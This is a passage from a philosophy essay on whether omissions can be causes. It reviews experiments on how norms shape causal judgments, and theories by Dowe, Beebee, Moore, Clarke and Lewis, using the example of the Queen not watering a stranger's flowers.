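A third experiment, with 121 people, tested judgments about actions. Scott and Frederick each take a dollar without permission from a jar that holds two, and Kathy then cannot buy milk. If Kathy needs one dollar, her failure to buy milk depends on each theft. If she needs two, either theft would have been enough, so the outcome is overdetermined. People rated each man as a cause on a seven-point scale. Both averaged 5.14 when Kathy needed one dollar, while Scott averaged 6.07 and Frederick 6.19 when she needed two. This supports Hitchcock's report that most people count each of two poisoners as a cause. It also shows that ordinary judgments follow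 dependence only loosely, since people call a theft that made no difference a cause but do not call Kate's omission one, even though the breakdown depended on it.

### Misremembering "allowed"

Survey participants may answer the question they guess the experimenter has in mind instead of the one asked, or give the answer that seems socially acceptable. Henne and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a memory task, using a method that Powell and colleagues had adapted from earlier work on language. In that earlier work, people read a story containing the sentence "Max finally gave Sam the money." If the story had mentioned that Max owed Sam money, they were more likely to misremember the verb as "paid", which fitted the story better.

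In the version for omissions, 136 people read a longer story about the K4 MAGNUM, in which one sentence said that Kate's not putting oil in the machine "allowed" it to break down. They later had to fill in the verb missing from that sentence. When Kate was the backup, 51 of 72 people (71%) wrote "caused" or another form of it, compared with 31 of 64 (48%) when she had no duty. The others correctly remembered "allowed".

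Because nobody asked these people for an opinion, the result is good evidence that norms affect how they understood the story, not just how they answer surveys. It is poor evidence that they deny Kate's omission was a cause, since almost half of those who read that she had no duty remembered a sentence that described it as one. That is more than twice the share who said so when asked directly. Perhaps "caused the machine to break down" is a more familiar phrase, and people fall back on it whatever the story. The experiment had no neutral story to show how often this happens.

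The denials might also be hasty and disappear if people thought harder. In a fifth experiment, 113 philosophy students at Arizona State University read one version of the oil story and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Kate's duty affected the students' judgments as before, and their test scores made no detectable difference. But the averages Henne and colleagues report for this comparison cover only 57 students. Those who got at least one question right averaged 8 on the combined scale, compared with 6.07 for those who got none right. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, or more reflective people could be somewhat readier to call omissions causes.

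### When people see the alternatives

Henne later doubted that his findings hold generally. In *Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (Henne, 2019), he reports three experiments with 1,942 people after exclusions. Participants saw pictures of a machine with a blue wire, a battery, a speaker and a safety switch. The switch's position showed whether the wire should be touching the battery. Participants then chose "causes" or "allows" to complete the sentence "The blue wire not touching the battery ___ the speaker to play music."

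People who saw only a picture of the wire off the battery and the music playing chose "causes" more often when the wire was supposed to be touching the battery, though the effect was much weaker than in the Bash Ball story. The norm had no detectable effect on others once they had also seen that the music stops when the wire touches the battery and that the speaker is sometimes silent when the wire is off it.

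In the next experiment, Henne also told people which combinations were impossible. They tended to choose "causes" when the wire being off the battery guaranteed music, and "allows" when it did not. Whether the wire was supposed to be touching the battery no longer affected their choice. He got the same results with a football video game in which a goalkeeper does not lunge for the ball and the other player scores.

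In *Norms and the meaning of omissive enabling conditions*, Henne, Bello and colleagues used the same machine with 796 people and got a more mixed result. When the pictures fitted only "allows", 74% of people chose that word, compared with 54% when the pictures fitted either word. The norm made no significant difference overall, but among people whose pictures fitted either word, 61% chose "allows" when the wire was where it ought to be and 49% when it was not.

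Choosing "allows" over "causes" is not the same as denying that something is a cause. Lewis's theory does not distinguish allowing from causing, and the music depended on the wire's position in both sets of pictures. The sets differed in whether the omission guaranteed the outcome. That difference cannot separate the gardener from the Queen, because neither omission guaranteed that the flowers would die.

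The experiments give a reason to be cautious about the denials. If norms matter most when people are told only what actually happened, then those who denied that Kate was a cause may not have been thinking about what would have happened if she had oiled the machine. Their answers would then be better evidence of which alternatives came to mind than of any settled opinion about causes.

Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg (2017), in *Marbles in inaction*, split judgments about omissions into two steps. People first pick out which omission to consider, such as the defender's rather than the goalkeeper's, and then work out what would have happened if the person had acted. In the paper's two experiments, which tested the second step, people treated an omission as a cause to the extent that they thought the outcome would have been different. The Queen meets this test as well as the gardener does,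 so if people still deny that she is a cause, the difference must arise in the first step.

Willemsen's experiments suggest how a genuine denial might arise. In *Omissions and expectations* (2018), she imagines agreeing to meet a friend, Pierre, at a café. He does not show up, and neither does anyone else in the world. She reports from four experiments that, in languages such as German, French, Italian and Polish, people consider the friend's not coming an omission and a stranger's not coming a "mere nothing". Someone with this view might say that the Queen did not cause the flowers' death because she did not omit anything. This denial would not solve the puzzle. The contradiction remains if we replace every "omission" in it with "absence", and people do count as causes some absences that are nobody's omission, such as a lack of rain.

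### Whether "cause" means "is to blame"

Most of the norm-breakers in these stories did something wrong, and something bad came of it. Rachel ran a red light, for example, and Kate neglected the oil. Perhaps people call them causes because they want to blame them. The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued that the wish to blame someone distorts people's judgments of causation. Henne and colleagues (2021) describe a study that supports this kind of view. People read about intentional and unintentional actions, and their judgments of causation and blame were highly correlated. But the correlation does not show that the wish to blame affects judgments of causation, since people would also blame those they already took to be causes.

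Clarke and colleagues raise a subtler possibility, which is more damaging to claim (4). Calling a driver one of the causes of a collision often suggests that she is at fault. Some participants may have rejected the statement about Greta because it sounded like an accusation, even though she was a cause by their own concept of causation. If "Kate caused the breakdown" also sounds like "Kate is to blame for the breakdown", then the 79% who said no were right that she was not to blame, but their answers don't show whether they considered her a cause, and Lewis could agree with all of them.

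The best evidence against this explanation comes from cases where nobody is to blame. The faulty traffic light scored higher as a cause than the driver who went through it. Hitchcock and Knobe had earlier described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is meant to touch it, but one day both do. People tended to agree that the red wire caused the short circuit (4.9 out of 7) and to disagree that the black wire did (2.7). Clarke and colleagues concede that English speakers say a bad wire is "to blame", so a defender of the blame explanation could extend it to machines. It is harder to extend it to Hitchcock and Knobe's finding that people still favour the norm-breaking event as the cause when the outcome is good.

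The examples of wires and traffic lights show that norms can affect causal judgments without moral blame, but blame may still have influenced the answers about Kate. The memory task does not rule this out, because a reader who blamed her while reading might well remember the story as one in which she caused the breakdown. A better test would be a story in which Kate has the duty but also a perfect excuse, such as being unconscious in hospital. If people still called her omission a cause, it would be hard to attribute their answers to blame.

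### How far the evidence reaches

The clearest denials come from small samples of 29 people in the Bash Ball story and 28 in the oil story. All were Americans whom Henne and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid 20 or 35 cents. The experimenters also dropped many participants for failing comprehension questions or leaving answers incomplete, including 17 of the 82 in the oil experiment. The effect of norms is better supported, since it recurs with other stories and much larger groups. But Danks, Rose and Machery (2013) object in *Demoralizing causation* that strong claims about norms in causal thinking rest on one narrow type of data about one type of causal judgment.

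Neither Clarke's group nor Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard asked about anyone as remote as the Queen. Zach is on Harmon's team, Kate knows the machine, and Greta is in the collision. People would presumably deny even more often that a stranger on another continent caused the breakdown. But the question would be odder, so it would be harder to tell whether they were rejecting the claim as false or as silly.

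Even if a large and lasting majority denied that the Queen is a cause, that might not show that she isn't one. Clarke and colleagues distinguish two views of concepts. On the first, a concept sets the conditions a thing must meet to fall under it, so if the ordinary concept of causation excludes Greta, Lewis was wrong about causation. On the second, a concept is part of a person's theory of the world, and theories can be mistaken, so people might exclude the Queen from their concept of causation and be wrong about her, as many are wrong about how a thrown ball falls. Clarke and colleagues do not choose between the two.

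Henne and colleagues hold that ordinary use partly determines what "causation" refers to, so the fact that most people deny that Kate's omission was a cause is evidence that it was not one. On this view, the minority's answers also count as ordinary use. Between a fifth and two fifths of participants said that someone who had broken no rule was a cause, and the share was highest when participants were asked about "one of the causes", the wording closest to Lewis's.

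## Whether not doing something can cause anything

Most people who read that Kate had no duty to oil the machine denied that she caused the breakdown, but nearly everyone agreed that Janet did. Some philosophers think people are right about Kate and wrong about Janet. They reject claim (1), that omissions can be causes, so on their view neither the Queen nor the gardener caused the flowers' death.

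In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, McGrath (2002) distinguishes two arguments that omissions cannot cause anything. The first is that only events can be causes, and omissions are not events. The second is that something physical, such as energy, must pass from a cause to its effect, and nothing passes from an omission. Beebee relies on the first argument, and defenders of process theories rely on the second.

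### Causes as physical connections

According to a process theory, a physical process links every cause to its effect. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, defends a version that he and Wesley Salmon developed. It uses conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, whose total in a closed system never changes, and it has two parts:

- A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. (An object's world-line is its path through space and time.)
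- A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

If someone throws a rock through a window, the rock carries momentum from the hand and transfers some of it to the glass, so the throw causes the breakage. If nobody throws a rock, no process connects the not-throwing to the intact window, so the not-throwing causes nothing. Sunlight transfers energy to the flowers and dries them out, but no process connects the flowers to a gardener who is painting a fence, or to the Queen. The theory implies claim (4) without appealing to promises or probabilities, but it also implies that the gardener didn't cause the flowers to dry out.

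Dowe does not think omissions are irrelevant. He holds that they stand in another relation to outcomes, "quasi-causation", which he defines by what would have caused what. His definition for omissions depends on one for prevention:

- Prevention: A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and there was some x such that A interacted causally with the process due to x, and x would have caused B if A had not occurred.
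- Omission: not-A quasi-caused B if B occurred, A did not, and there was some x such that x caused B, and A would have prevented B by interacting with x if A had occurred.

Hot weather killed the flowers, and water from the gardener's can would have interrupted the drying and saved them. His failure to water them therefore quasi-caused their death. The Queen's watering them would have saved them in the same way, so her failure to do so also quasi-caused their death.

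Dowe accepts such results. One of his examples is a person who "fails" to hire a plane, fly to the Antarctic and save some penguins from a shark. He explains why nobody would blame this person for the penguins' deaths by appealing to knowledge, intention, duties of care and remoteness, which he thinks both sides of the debate can use. He therefore treats the Queen as Lewis does, but uses a different word for the relation.

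He gives two reasons why people call quasi-causation causation. First, it is often hard to tell the two apart. Smoking may lead to heart disease by stopping normal processes from reaching certain cells, so what looks like ordinary causation would work through an absence. Second, the difference rarely matters in practice. Someone who wants the flowers dead can pour weedkiller on them or make sure nobody waters them, and either method works.

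### Death by disconnection

The main problem with denying that absences can be causes is that it rules out what Jonathan Schaffer calls causation by disconnection. If absences cannot be causes, beheading people does not cause their deaths. The axe gives energy to the neck, but the brain cells die because blood no longer brings them oxygen, not because of anything the axe passed on to them.

Causal chains often include an absence. In Bernstein's example from *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, a bullet pierces a heart, and the absence of oxygen is a link in the middle of the chain. Schaffer points out that firing a gun also works this way. Pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring, not the finger, supplies the energy that drives the hammer. Even the finger moves because calcium shifts a protein that was blocking the muscle from contracting.

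Dowe accepts that holding someone's head under water only quasi-causes her death, because it works by keeping oxygen from her. He argues that intuitions about particular cases cannot settle the matter, since people before Copernicus would have found it intuitively clear that the sun rises. His position is consistent, but people learn what causing a death is partly from examples like drownings, beheadings and shootings. If all of these are only quasi-causation, it is hard to see why the rarer relation should be the one called causation.

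The flowers raise a similar difficulty. A plant in a drought dies largely because water no longer reaches its leaves, so the hot weather may only have quasi-caused their death. Dowe's definition of omission would then not apply as it stands, because it requires x, here the heat, to be a real cause. He offers the definition only as a sufficient condition and allows for more complicated chains, so he can still count the gardener's omission as a quasi-cause. But the heat, the gardener and the Queen would then all be quasi-causes. The theory would no longer count the heat, one of the most obvious causes of the flowers' death, as a real cause, and it would still not distinguish the gardener from the Queen.

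Lewis's starker example is a void, a region with no air or anything else in it, which would kill anyone thrown into it. He thought that simply stating the view that the void is not deadly was enough to refute it. Beebee accepts the view. If a neighbour threw Flora into the void, events inside Flora's body, such as the boiling of her blood, would cause her death. On Beebee's view, the absence of the forces that normally keep people alive would explain those events, but the void would not cause anything.

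Clarke, in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists*, shows how many ordinary claims are false if absences cause nothing. In 2017 the United Nations warned of famine in Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen and declared one in part of South Sudan. Its Secretary General gave lack of money and the blocking of aid workers as reasons. If absences cause nothing, the lack of food did not cause any of the deaths, and the armed groups that blocked aid workers did not cause the lack of deliveries. Scientists also make many claims of this kind. Clarke suspects that a theory that rejects them all may describe something real that isn't causation.

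### Moore's second ground for liability

The problem is harder for the legal philosopher Michael Moore. According to Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, Moore believes that causing harm is central to what a criminal deserves, and that whether a defendant caused harm is a question of metaphysics, not of legal policy. He also denies that omissions cause anything. Yet courts convict parents who let their children starve, and Moore does not oppose these convictions.

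Moore bases responsibility for omissions on counterfactual dependence instead of causation. The parents are responsible because their child would have lived if they had fed it. Moore considers this a weaker ground for responsibility than causing a death, which helps to explain why the law punishes far fewer omissions than acts. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but she is excused because she had no duty to do so, and criminal law generally requires a duty before it punishes an omission. For Moore, then, duty makes the gardener responsible and not the Queen, but neither of them caused the plants to die.

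In a 2012 review of Moore's book, Schaffer replied that cases of disconnection are a problem for this division. Beheading kills by cutting off the blood supply that would have kept the victim alive. If causation cannot pass through an absence, the killer is responsible only on Moore's weaker ground, as someone who removed a safeguard. But beheading and shooting are clear cases of killing, and few people would think a murderer deserves less punishment because a gun's trigger works by releasing a catch that held back the spring.

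Two cases from Bernstein support the same conclusion. In the first, a weapon will kill innocent civilians if someone presses a lever. In the second, it will kill them unless that person presses it. Bernstein finds no causal, explanatory or moral difference between pressing the lever in the first case and leaving it alone in the second. Moore could answer that someone who can save the civilians just by pressing a lever has an unusually strong duty to do so, and that this duty makes up for the weaker ground. This answer does not work for beheading, where the killer breaks the ordinary duty not to kill.

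Lawyers have also objected. Alexander, who doubts that causing harm matters to what criminals deserve but grants it for the sake of argument, concludes that replacing causation with dependence gives counterintuitive results. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, notes that law and ordinary life routinely treat omissions as causes, while Moore insists this is a fundamental error. Wright's point does not settle whether omissions are causes, because a court that spoke only of dependence and duty could reach the same verdicts in most omission cases. But it shows that Moore is asking courts to give up a way of speaking that has caused them little trouble. For shootings and beheadings, he would have to explain why dependence, the weaker ground, justifies the heaviest sentences.

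### How an omission could explain without causing

Beebee pictures the causal history of the world as a network of events joined by causal relations. The gardener's failure to water the flowers is not part of this network. She still claims that the flowers died because he did not water them, relying on Lewis's account of explanation, in which an explanation need only give some information about an event's causal history.

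Suppose Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy. Then Kennedy died because somebody shot him, but "somebody shot him" doesn't refer to another event besides Oswald's shot. We learn from the statement that a shooting was part of the history of Kennedy's death, but not which shooting. In the same way, we can learn from a statement that something was missing from a history.

"The flowers died because the gardener did not water them" conveys that the history of their death included no watering by the gardener. Beebee thinks it also conveys that if he had watered them, the roots would have taken up the water, which would have sustained the cells. This information about what would have caused the flowers to live is relevant to their death, although it names none of the causes of their death.

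"The flowers died because the Queen did not water them" conveys the same kind of information, and Beebee accepts that it is true. She distinguishes true explanations from adequate ones, which must also suit the reason for asking. An answer about the Queen would badly mislead an owner who wants to know whom to blame. Beebee writes that it is also true that she attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her, but hardly anyone who asked would be satisfied with that. In her view, people who deny such statements mistake an unhelpful explanation for a false one. She therefore lets norms affect which explanations we choose but not what causes what, because she thinks human standards have no place in causation.

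Restating the puzzle's four claims in terms of explanation makes Beebee's position clearer: (1) omissions can explain outcomes; (2) if an outcome depends on something distinct from it, that thing explains it; (3) the flowers would have lived if the Queen had watered them; and (4) her not watering them does not explain their death. These claims contradict one another as the originals did, and Beebee gives up the last one, as Lewis gave up the original claim (4). She concedes that believers in absence causation can tell the same story, and claims only that hers is no less plausible. The Queen example therefore gives no reason to prefer Beebee's view to Lewis's, and the case for her view has to rest on the picture of causation as a network of events.

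McGrath raised a related objection to an earlier draft of Beebee's paper. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, doesn't water it either. If people call an omission a cause whenever it is part of an adequate explanation, they should call Carlos's omission a cause, unless Beebee can say why it explains less than Barry's. The published paper explains the difference only by appealing to what the listener wants to know.

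McGrath also thinks the view breaks a link between causing and being responsible. Barry is responsible for the plant's death and Carlos is not, and it is natural to connect this with Barry's omission being a cause. That connection is lost if neither omission is a cause. Beebee could answer, as Moore does, that Barry is responsible simply because the death depended on his omission and he broke a promise. She would then need to show that responsibility does not require causation, which Sartorio has argued on other grounds.

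### Whether people confuse the two

Beebee holds that people who call the gardener's failure a cause do not distinguish causing something from explaining it. Henne and colleagues tested this with 148 economics students at Arizona State University. The students took the Cognitive Reflection Test and then read one of the two versions of the oil story. One group judged whether her not putting oil in the machine caused it to break down, and the other judged whether the machine broke down because she did not put oil in it.

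On the same 14-point scale as in the earlier experiments, "caused" averaged 10.73 and "because" averaged 10.63. The researchers reasoned that people who think harder should be less likely to confuse causation with explanation, so if Beebee were right, people who scored high on the reflection test should have been less willing to call Kate's omission a cause. Scores on the test made no detectable difference, though Kate's duty still affected the answers.

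This is weak evidence against Beebee, and Henne and colleagues call for further studies because the inference rests on a negative result. A study can miss a real difference, especially a small one, and judging by the statistics they report, the comparison between "caused" and "because" covered only 82 of the 148 students. Someone who avoids the reflection test's tempting wrong answers may also never have thought about whether an explanation has to name a cause. Some researchers suspect that the test mainly measures skill with numbers.

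The nearly equal averages do not count against Beebee. If people confuse causing with explaining, they should rate the two statements about the same, as these students did. A clear gap between the ratings would be harder for her to explain. The modest gap that Livengood and Machery found in their story about the climber suggests that people can see a difference between causing and explaining.

Clarke argues that Beebee attributes an unlikely mistake to people, and that they more often mistake a pointless remark for a false one. Beebee also relies on this second mistake to explain why people deny that the flowers died because the Queen did not water them. She therefore has to attribute two errors to ordinary speakers, one about the gardener and one about the Queen, while Lewis needs only the one about the Queen.

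In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle (2013) reject Beebee's, Dowe's and Schaffer's accounts. They recommend starting from contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another, and leaving scientists to investigate the processes that actually produced the outcome.

### What the gardener did instead

Someone who thinks that only events are causes could still count omissions as causes by identifying each omission with an event. According to Bernstein, Schaffer holds that if a gardener paints his fence when he should be watering a plant, his failure to water it is the same event as the painting, described negatively. Lewis had earlier considered this idea, suggesting that Fred's omission was his nap.

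This does not help a process theorist, because no energy passes from the fence to the flowers, but it changes what the dependence test implies about the Queen. Suppose she was walking her dogs at Balmoral, so that her omission was the walk. If she had not gone for a walk, she would have stayed indoors and read, and the flowers would still have died. Their death does not depend on her walk, so the walk did not cause it.

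But the gardener may not count as a cause either, for the same reason. The flowers' death depends on his painting if he would otherwise have watered them, but not if he would otherwise have taken a nap. So a gardener with one distraction would be a cause of the death, while a lazier gardener with several would not. Even the first result is odd, since it makes painting a fence a cause of the flowers' death, much as the Prince of Wales's biscuit seemed to kill the plant.

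Lewis handled Fred's case by supposing away the nap only insofar as it was an omission. For the gardener, this means supposing that he watered the flowers instead of painting, which makes him a cause again even if other things would also have distracted him. For the Queen, it means supposing that she watered the flowers instead of walking her dogs. They would then have lived, so she is a cause again too. Identifying omissions with actual events therefore excludes the Queen as a cause only on a reading that also excludes the lazy gardener.

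Bernstein raises other difficulties. If watering takes ten minutes and the gardener could have done it at any time in the week, no particular ten minutes of activity is his failure to do it. If the omission is his painting or his snack or his nap, the cause is an "either-or" event, which many philosophers find implausible. If it is all of them together, there seems to be no principled way to avoid including every event in the world that is not a watering of the plant. One event would also be countless omissions, differing only in how we describe them. Bernstein's typing would be both a failure to score a goal and a failure to cook a nine-course meal, and the Queen's walk would be her failure to water each dry plant on Earth.

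### Derivative causation

Lewis also described a compromise, though he did not adopt it. He used the word "biff" for whatever physical relation links ordinary causes to their effects, perhaps a transfer of energy or momentum. On this compromise, the absence of any event of kind C directly causes an event e if such an event would or might have biffed some event incompatible with e. If the gardener had watered the flowers, the water would have biffed their survival, which is incompatible with their death, so the absence of his watering caused their death.

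Lewis doubted that this could be a complete theory, because in other possible worlds something different from biff might play the same role. He also worried that adding definitions for each kind of absence produces an arbitrary list instead of a single thing, causation. Clarke, who adopts the strategy, replies that the items on the list have much in common. Causes affect the chances of their effects, provide evidence of them, help to explain them and offer ways of changing them, and absences do all of this as well as events do. In his version, causation between events is basic and causation by absences is derivative, but both are real.

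Dowe gives a very similar list to show why people don't need to separate quasi-causation from causation in practice. He and Clarke largely agree about how omissions are related to outcomes, but disagree about whether that relation is causation. Dowe thinks that people sense a difference between claims about absences and claims about events, and that only his distinction explains it. Clarke's distinction between basic and derivative causation explains it equally well, without implying that "hunger kills" is false.

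The definition also makes the Queen a cause, because the flowers would have survived if she had watered them. Clarke considers a parallel case in which the United Kingdom fails to pay the famine relief it has pledged. The Queen does not donate a large sum of her own either, though she never promised to and nobody expected it. Each payment would have saved lives, so the definition counts both omissions as causes of deaths. Clarke explores accepting this result and saying that people who deny the Queen caused any of the deaths confuse whether her omission was a cause with whether it is worth mentioning.

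## Accepting that the Queen is a cause

Clarke suggests that people confuse whether the Queen's omission was a cause with whether it is worth mentioning. This idea goes back to Lewis, who gave up claim (4) and kept the puzzle's other claims.

We can count the Queen's omission as a cause without treating absences as a strange kind of thing. Lewis (2000) says in *Causation as Influence* that where there is an absence, nothing relevant is present. But the statement "the Queen did not water the flowers" is still true, and the dependence test needs only that statement, since we apply the test by considering what would have happened if the statement had been false.

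Lewis admitted that his view lets in far more causation than people would normally want to mention. It implies, for example, that the absence of nerve gas is keeping everyone in an ordinary room alive. He thought that those who deny that absences cause anything must explain why we sometimes say that one did, while those who agree with him must explain why we often refuse to say so, even when the outcome depended on the absence. He thought his own side had the easier task, because there are many reasons not to say something true. It might be irrelevant, misleading, or already known to everyone.

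### How a true statement can mislead

Lewis relied here on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how speakers convey more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a remark is relevant to the conversation and work out what else would have to be true for it to be relevant. Grice called this extra message a conversational implicature. Bebb and Beebee (2024), in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, give the example of a driver who needs petrol and asks where the nearest petrol station is. Someone answers that there is one just down the road, knowing that it is closed. The answer is true, but it would help the driver only if the station were open, so the driver concludes that it is. The speaker could have cancelled this implicature by adding "but it's closed", which does not contradict the rest of the answer.

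Suppose the owner of the flowers comes home and asks what caused them to die, and a neighbour answers, "The Queen's not watering them was a cause." If Lewis is right, the answer is true, but it misleads the owner in the same way:

- She assumes that the answer is relevant to her question, which she asked because she wants to know who let her down.
- She already knows that the Queen did not water the flowers, and that water from anyone would have saved them, so the words themselves tell her nothing new.
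- The answer would be worth giving only if something set the Queen apart from the billions of other people who stayed away, such as a promise to come.
- She concludes that there was something of the kind, and she is wrong.

A helpful neighbour therefore doesn't mention the Queen. Naming the gardener has a similar implicature, that somebody was counting on him, but this one is true. Lewis's explanation also predicts that the remark about the Queen won't mislead anyone if the neighbour adds that the same goes for everyone else alive and that she had no reason to come. This seems right, though the remark would still be strange.

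Another of Lewis's remarks helps to explain why the claim sounds false. In his 1986 postscripts, Lewis held that the Big Bang is a cause of every death but never killed anyone. He suggested that to kill is to cause death in a way that does not depend much on the surrounding circumstances. A shot at point-blank range would kill in almost any circumstances. A letter of recommendation can also lead to deaths, by changing who gets which job, who marries whom and so who is born and later dies, but many small differences would have broken that chain.

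Lewis was discussing acts, but the distinction can also apply to omissions. Once the gardener had failed to come, little except rain or an unusually kind neighbour would have saved the flowers. The Queen's absence would have done no harm if the gardener had done his job. People who deny that she caused the flowers' death may be thinking of something like killing, and Lewis could agree that she did nothing like that.

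### Denying and believing

McGrath objects that Lewis's appeal to rules of conversation can explain only why people do not mention Carlos, the Australian who has never heard of Alice's plant. It does not explain why Alice, if asked, would say that his not watering the plant was not a cause of its death. McGrath contrasts this with one of Grice's cases. Someone standing in front of a red British pillar box in daylight would not normally say "That looks red to me", because it would suggest doubt about the colour. Grice had to explain only why people do not say this, not why they would deny it.

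McGrath also objects that Alice believes what she says. A lover might say "I don't like you, I love you!" to someone he does like, and pragmatics, the study of how people use sentences in conversation, can explain why. But if he were confused about whether he likes her, pragmatics could not explain his confusion. Similarly, if Carlos's omission was a cause, Alice is confused about causation, and a rule about what to say does not explain that.

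The answers about Kate and the unoiled machine support McGrath's description of what people do. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) makes the same complaint against Lewis, using the Dalai Lama's failure to water a plant, and treats the explicit denial as part of the ordinary practice that a theory should capture.

One reply McGrath considers appeals to pragmatics, which can sometimes explain why people say false things. For example, Professor Jones tells a group of hungry philosophers that there are no Indian restaurants nearby. There is one, but it does not admit philosophers, for reasons that would take too long to explain. What he says is false but more helpful than the truth. McGrath sees no obvious explanation of this kind for Carlos, but there may be one if Alice is asked directly whether he caused the plant's death. Saying yes would suggest that Carlos had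 some special part in the death, while saying no would be false, according to Lewis, but would give a better idea of what happened.

This may explain what Alice says, but it does not address McGrath's point about belief. Jones knows about the restaurant and would admit that it exists if a colleague had noticed it, but Alice does not secretly think that Carlos's omission was a cause.

Perhaps Alice is only objecting to the word "cause", without denying that the plant's death depended on Carlos, just as a lover who says "I don't like you" is objecting that "like" is too weak a word. To defend Lewis, though, she must also believe that Carlos's omission was literally a cause, and some evidence suggests that people don't believe this. Bebb and Beebee describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008) with a story in which an outcome depended on two people, only one of whom broke a rule. Participants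 judged what it would be most appropriate for a witness to say in a conversation where the rule-breaker was irrelevant, and what the witness believed. They rated the rule-follower highly as someone to mention, but much lower than the rule-breaker as what the witness believed to be the explanation. Bebb and Beebee concede that this is bad news for a view like Lewis's, although the study was very small.

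Lewis could also say that Alice is wrong. Many people would deny that Caesar's birth was a cause of his death, and McGrath allows that they may not have thought the matter through. Once they saw that a chain of causes links the two, and accepted that a cause of a cause is a cause, they should change their minds. But McGrath thinks Alice would not change hers if told that the plant would have lived had Carlos watered it. Alice would agree, and would conclude that dependence is not enough for causation.

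Clarke and colleagues' results partly support McGrath. Explaining that the collision depended on Greta's driving did not make people more willing to call her a cause, although they were more willing to agree after the physics student's remark.

Lewis also cannot freely attribute error to ordinary causal judgments, since he himself wrote, against theories of causation that assume determinism, that "an analysis that imputes widespread error is prima facie implausible". Bernstein observes in *Intuitions and The Metaphysics of Causation* that metaphysicians dislike appeals to intuition but constantly use intuitions as evidence, including the intuition that Barack Obama's failure to water a plant did not cause its death.

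But Lewis also said that a theory should agree with common sense when the common-sense answer is firm and uncontroversial and the case is not too far-fetched. In other cases, we should accept the answer of whichever theory does best on the clear ones. In the experiments, a sizeable minority disagreed with the usual answer that the Queen is not a cause, so that answer is controversial, and a royal visit to a stranger's flower bed is certainly far-fetched. This is a better defence than the appeal to conversation, because it does not require people to believe secretly that the Queen is a cause. But it works only if Lewis's theory does best on the clear cases, and preemption and overdetermination make that doubtful.

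### What egalitarianism offers

Lewis's position on the Queen is part of a wider view, egalitarianism about causes, which holds that everything an outcome depended on is equally a cause. In Bebb and Beebee's example, the sending of an email depends on the sender pressing a button, but also on the electricity supply, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. Singling out the button press as the cause is called causal selection. Lewis called the principles behind such choices "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them.

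The main attraction of egalitarianism is that it makes causation independent of human interests, like the order of two events in time. Bebb and Beebee illustrate the alternative with a story by Knobe and Fraser. An administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she has to write down an important message. Assistants may take the pens and professors may not, and people tend to agree that the professor caused the problem and disagree that the assistant did. If the rule had been reversed, they would presumably have named the assistant, although both would have acted just as they did. On this alternative view, the Queen would be the cause if she had made the promise instead of the gardener, even if both had spent the week the same way.

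Bebb and Beebee list some uses for a concept that ignores such rules. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, needs to identify those consequences before judging the act. A court may need to know what harm a defendant's negligence did before deciding whether the defendant is liable. Both need a neutral concept, but it does not have to be what "cause" ordinarily means. Hitchcock and Knobe, who think that norms affect which things are causes, also accept an underlying structure of dependence that norms do not affect, and a court could use that. A test based on it would exclude hardly anyone, since the Queen's omission would pass along with the gardener's.

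So an egalitarian must show that this neutral relation is causation itself. Bebb and Beebee therefore separate the claim that causation is independent of our interests from the claim that our ordinary concept of causation is egalitarian. A philosopher could accept the first claim and reject the second by holding that metaphysics needs a better concept than the ordinary one. The Queen would then be a cause in the philosopher's sense, but people who deny that she is a cause would be right in the ordinary sense. Bebb and Beebee set this option aside because they are interested in the ordinary concept.

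### Whether the experiments refute it

Bebb and Beebee call the effect of norms on causal judgments one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy, but argue that it does not refute egalitarianism. An egalitarian can say that the psychological process behind the judgments produces errors, or that people's answers do not express their beliefs about causes.

Finding out what the process is would not show whether it produces errors. Blanchard and Schaffer accept Hitchcock and Knobe's account of the process but call it a bias, while Hitchcock and Knobe consider it a competent use of the concept of causation. Other researchers disagree in the same way. Livengood and Sytsma think the ordinary concept of causation resembles that of responsibility, so people who favour the rule-breaker are using the concept of causation correctly. Samland and Waldmann think people hear a question about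 causes as one about who is accountable, so their answers are little evidence of their concept of causation.

One experiment by Samland and Waldmann gives egalitarians some encouragement. Tom, a gardener, has read that two insecticides used together can kill plants, so he forbids his assistants to use one of them. Alex uses the permitted one, Benni the forbidden one, and the plants that get both dry up. People who read a description of this rated Benni as more of a cause than Alex. Others learned how the insecticides worked from a series of slides, in which plants stayed healthy with either one and dried up with both, and their ratings of the two assistants did not differ significantly. The facts were the same in both versions, so Bebb and Beebee infer that people must be making a mistake in one of them. If so, those who reject egalitarianism also have to say that people make mistakes. But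 if Samland and Waldmann are right that the groups understood the question differently, neither group need be mistaken.

Many experiments are also worded in ways that don't rule out Lewis's explanation. One study asked participants to name the "primary cause" of an accident, but an egalitarian can agree that some causes matter more to us than others. In the pen story, participants rated either the professor or the assistant, and those who rated the assistant had no way to add that she had done nothing wrong. Bebb and Beebee recommend letting people choose all the causes at once. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When the options included "both", over 90% of participants chose it.

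Kate's case is harder to explain away, because participants could have named both her and Janet. But they could not explain that Kate had no duty, so an implicature may have influenced their answers. Buckwalter's result does not settle Kate's case either, since both of his characters did something. Bebb and Beebee conclude that the existing experiments do not decide the question. Egalitarians can therefore keep their view, but the experiments give them no positive reason to hold it.

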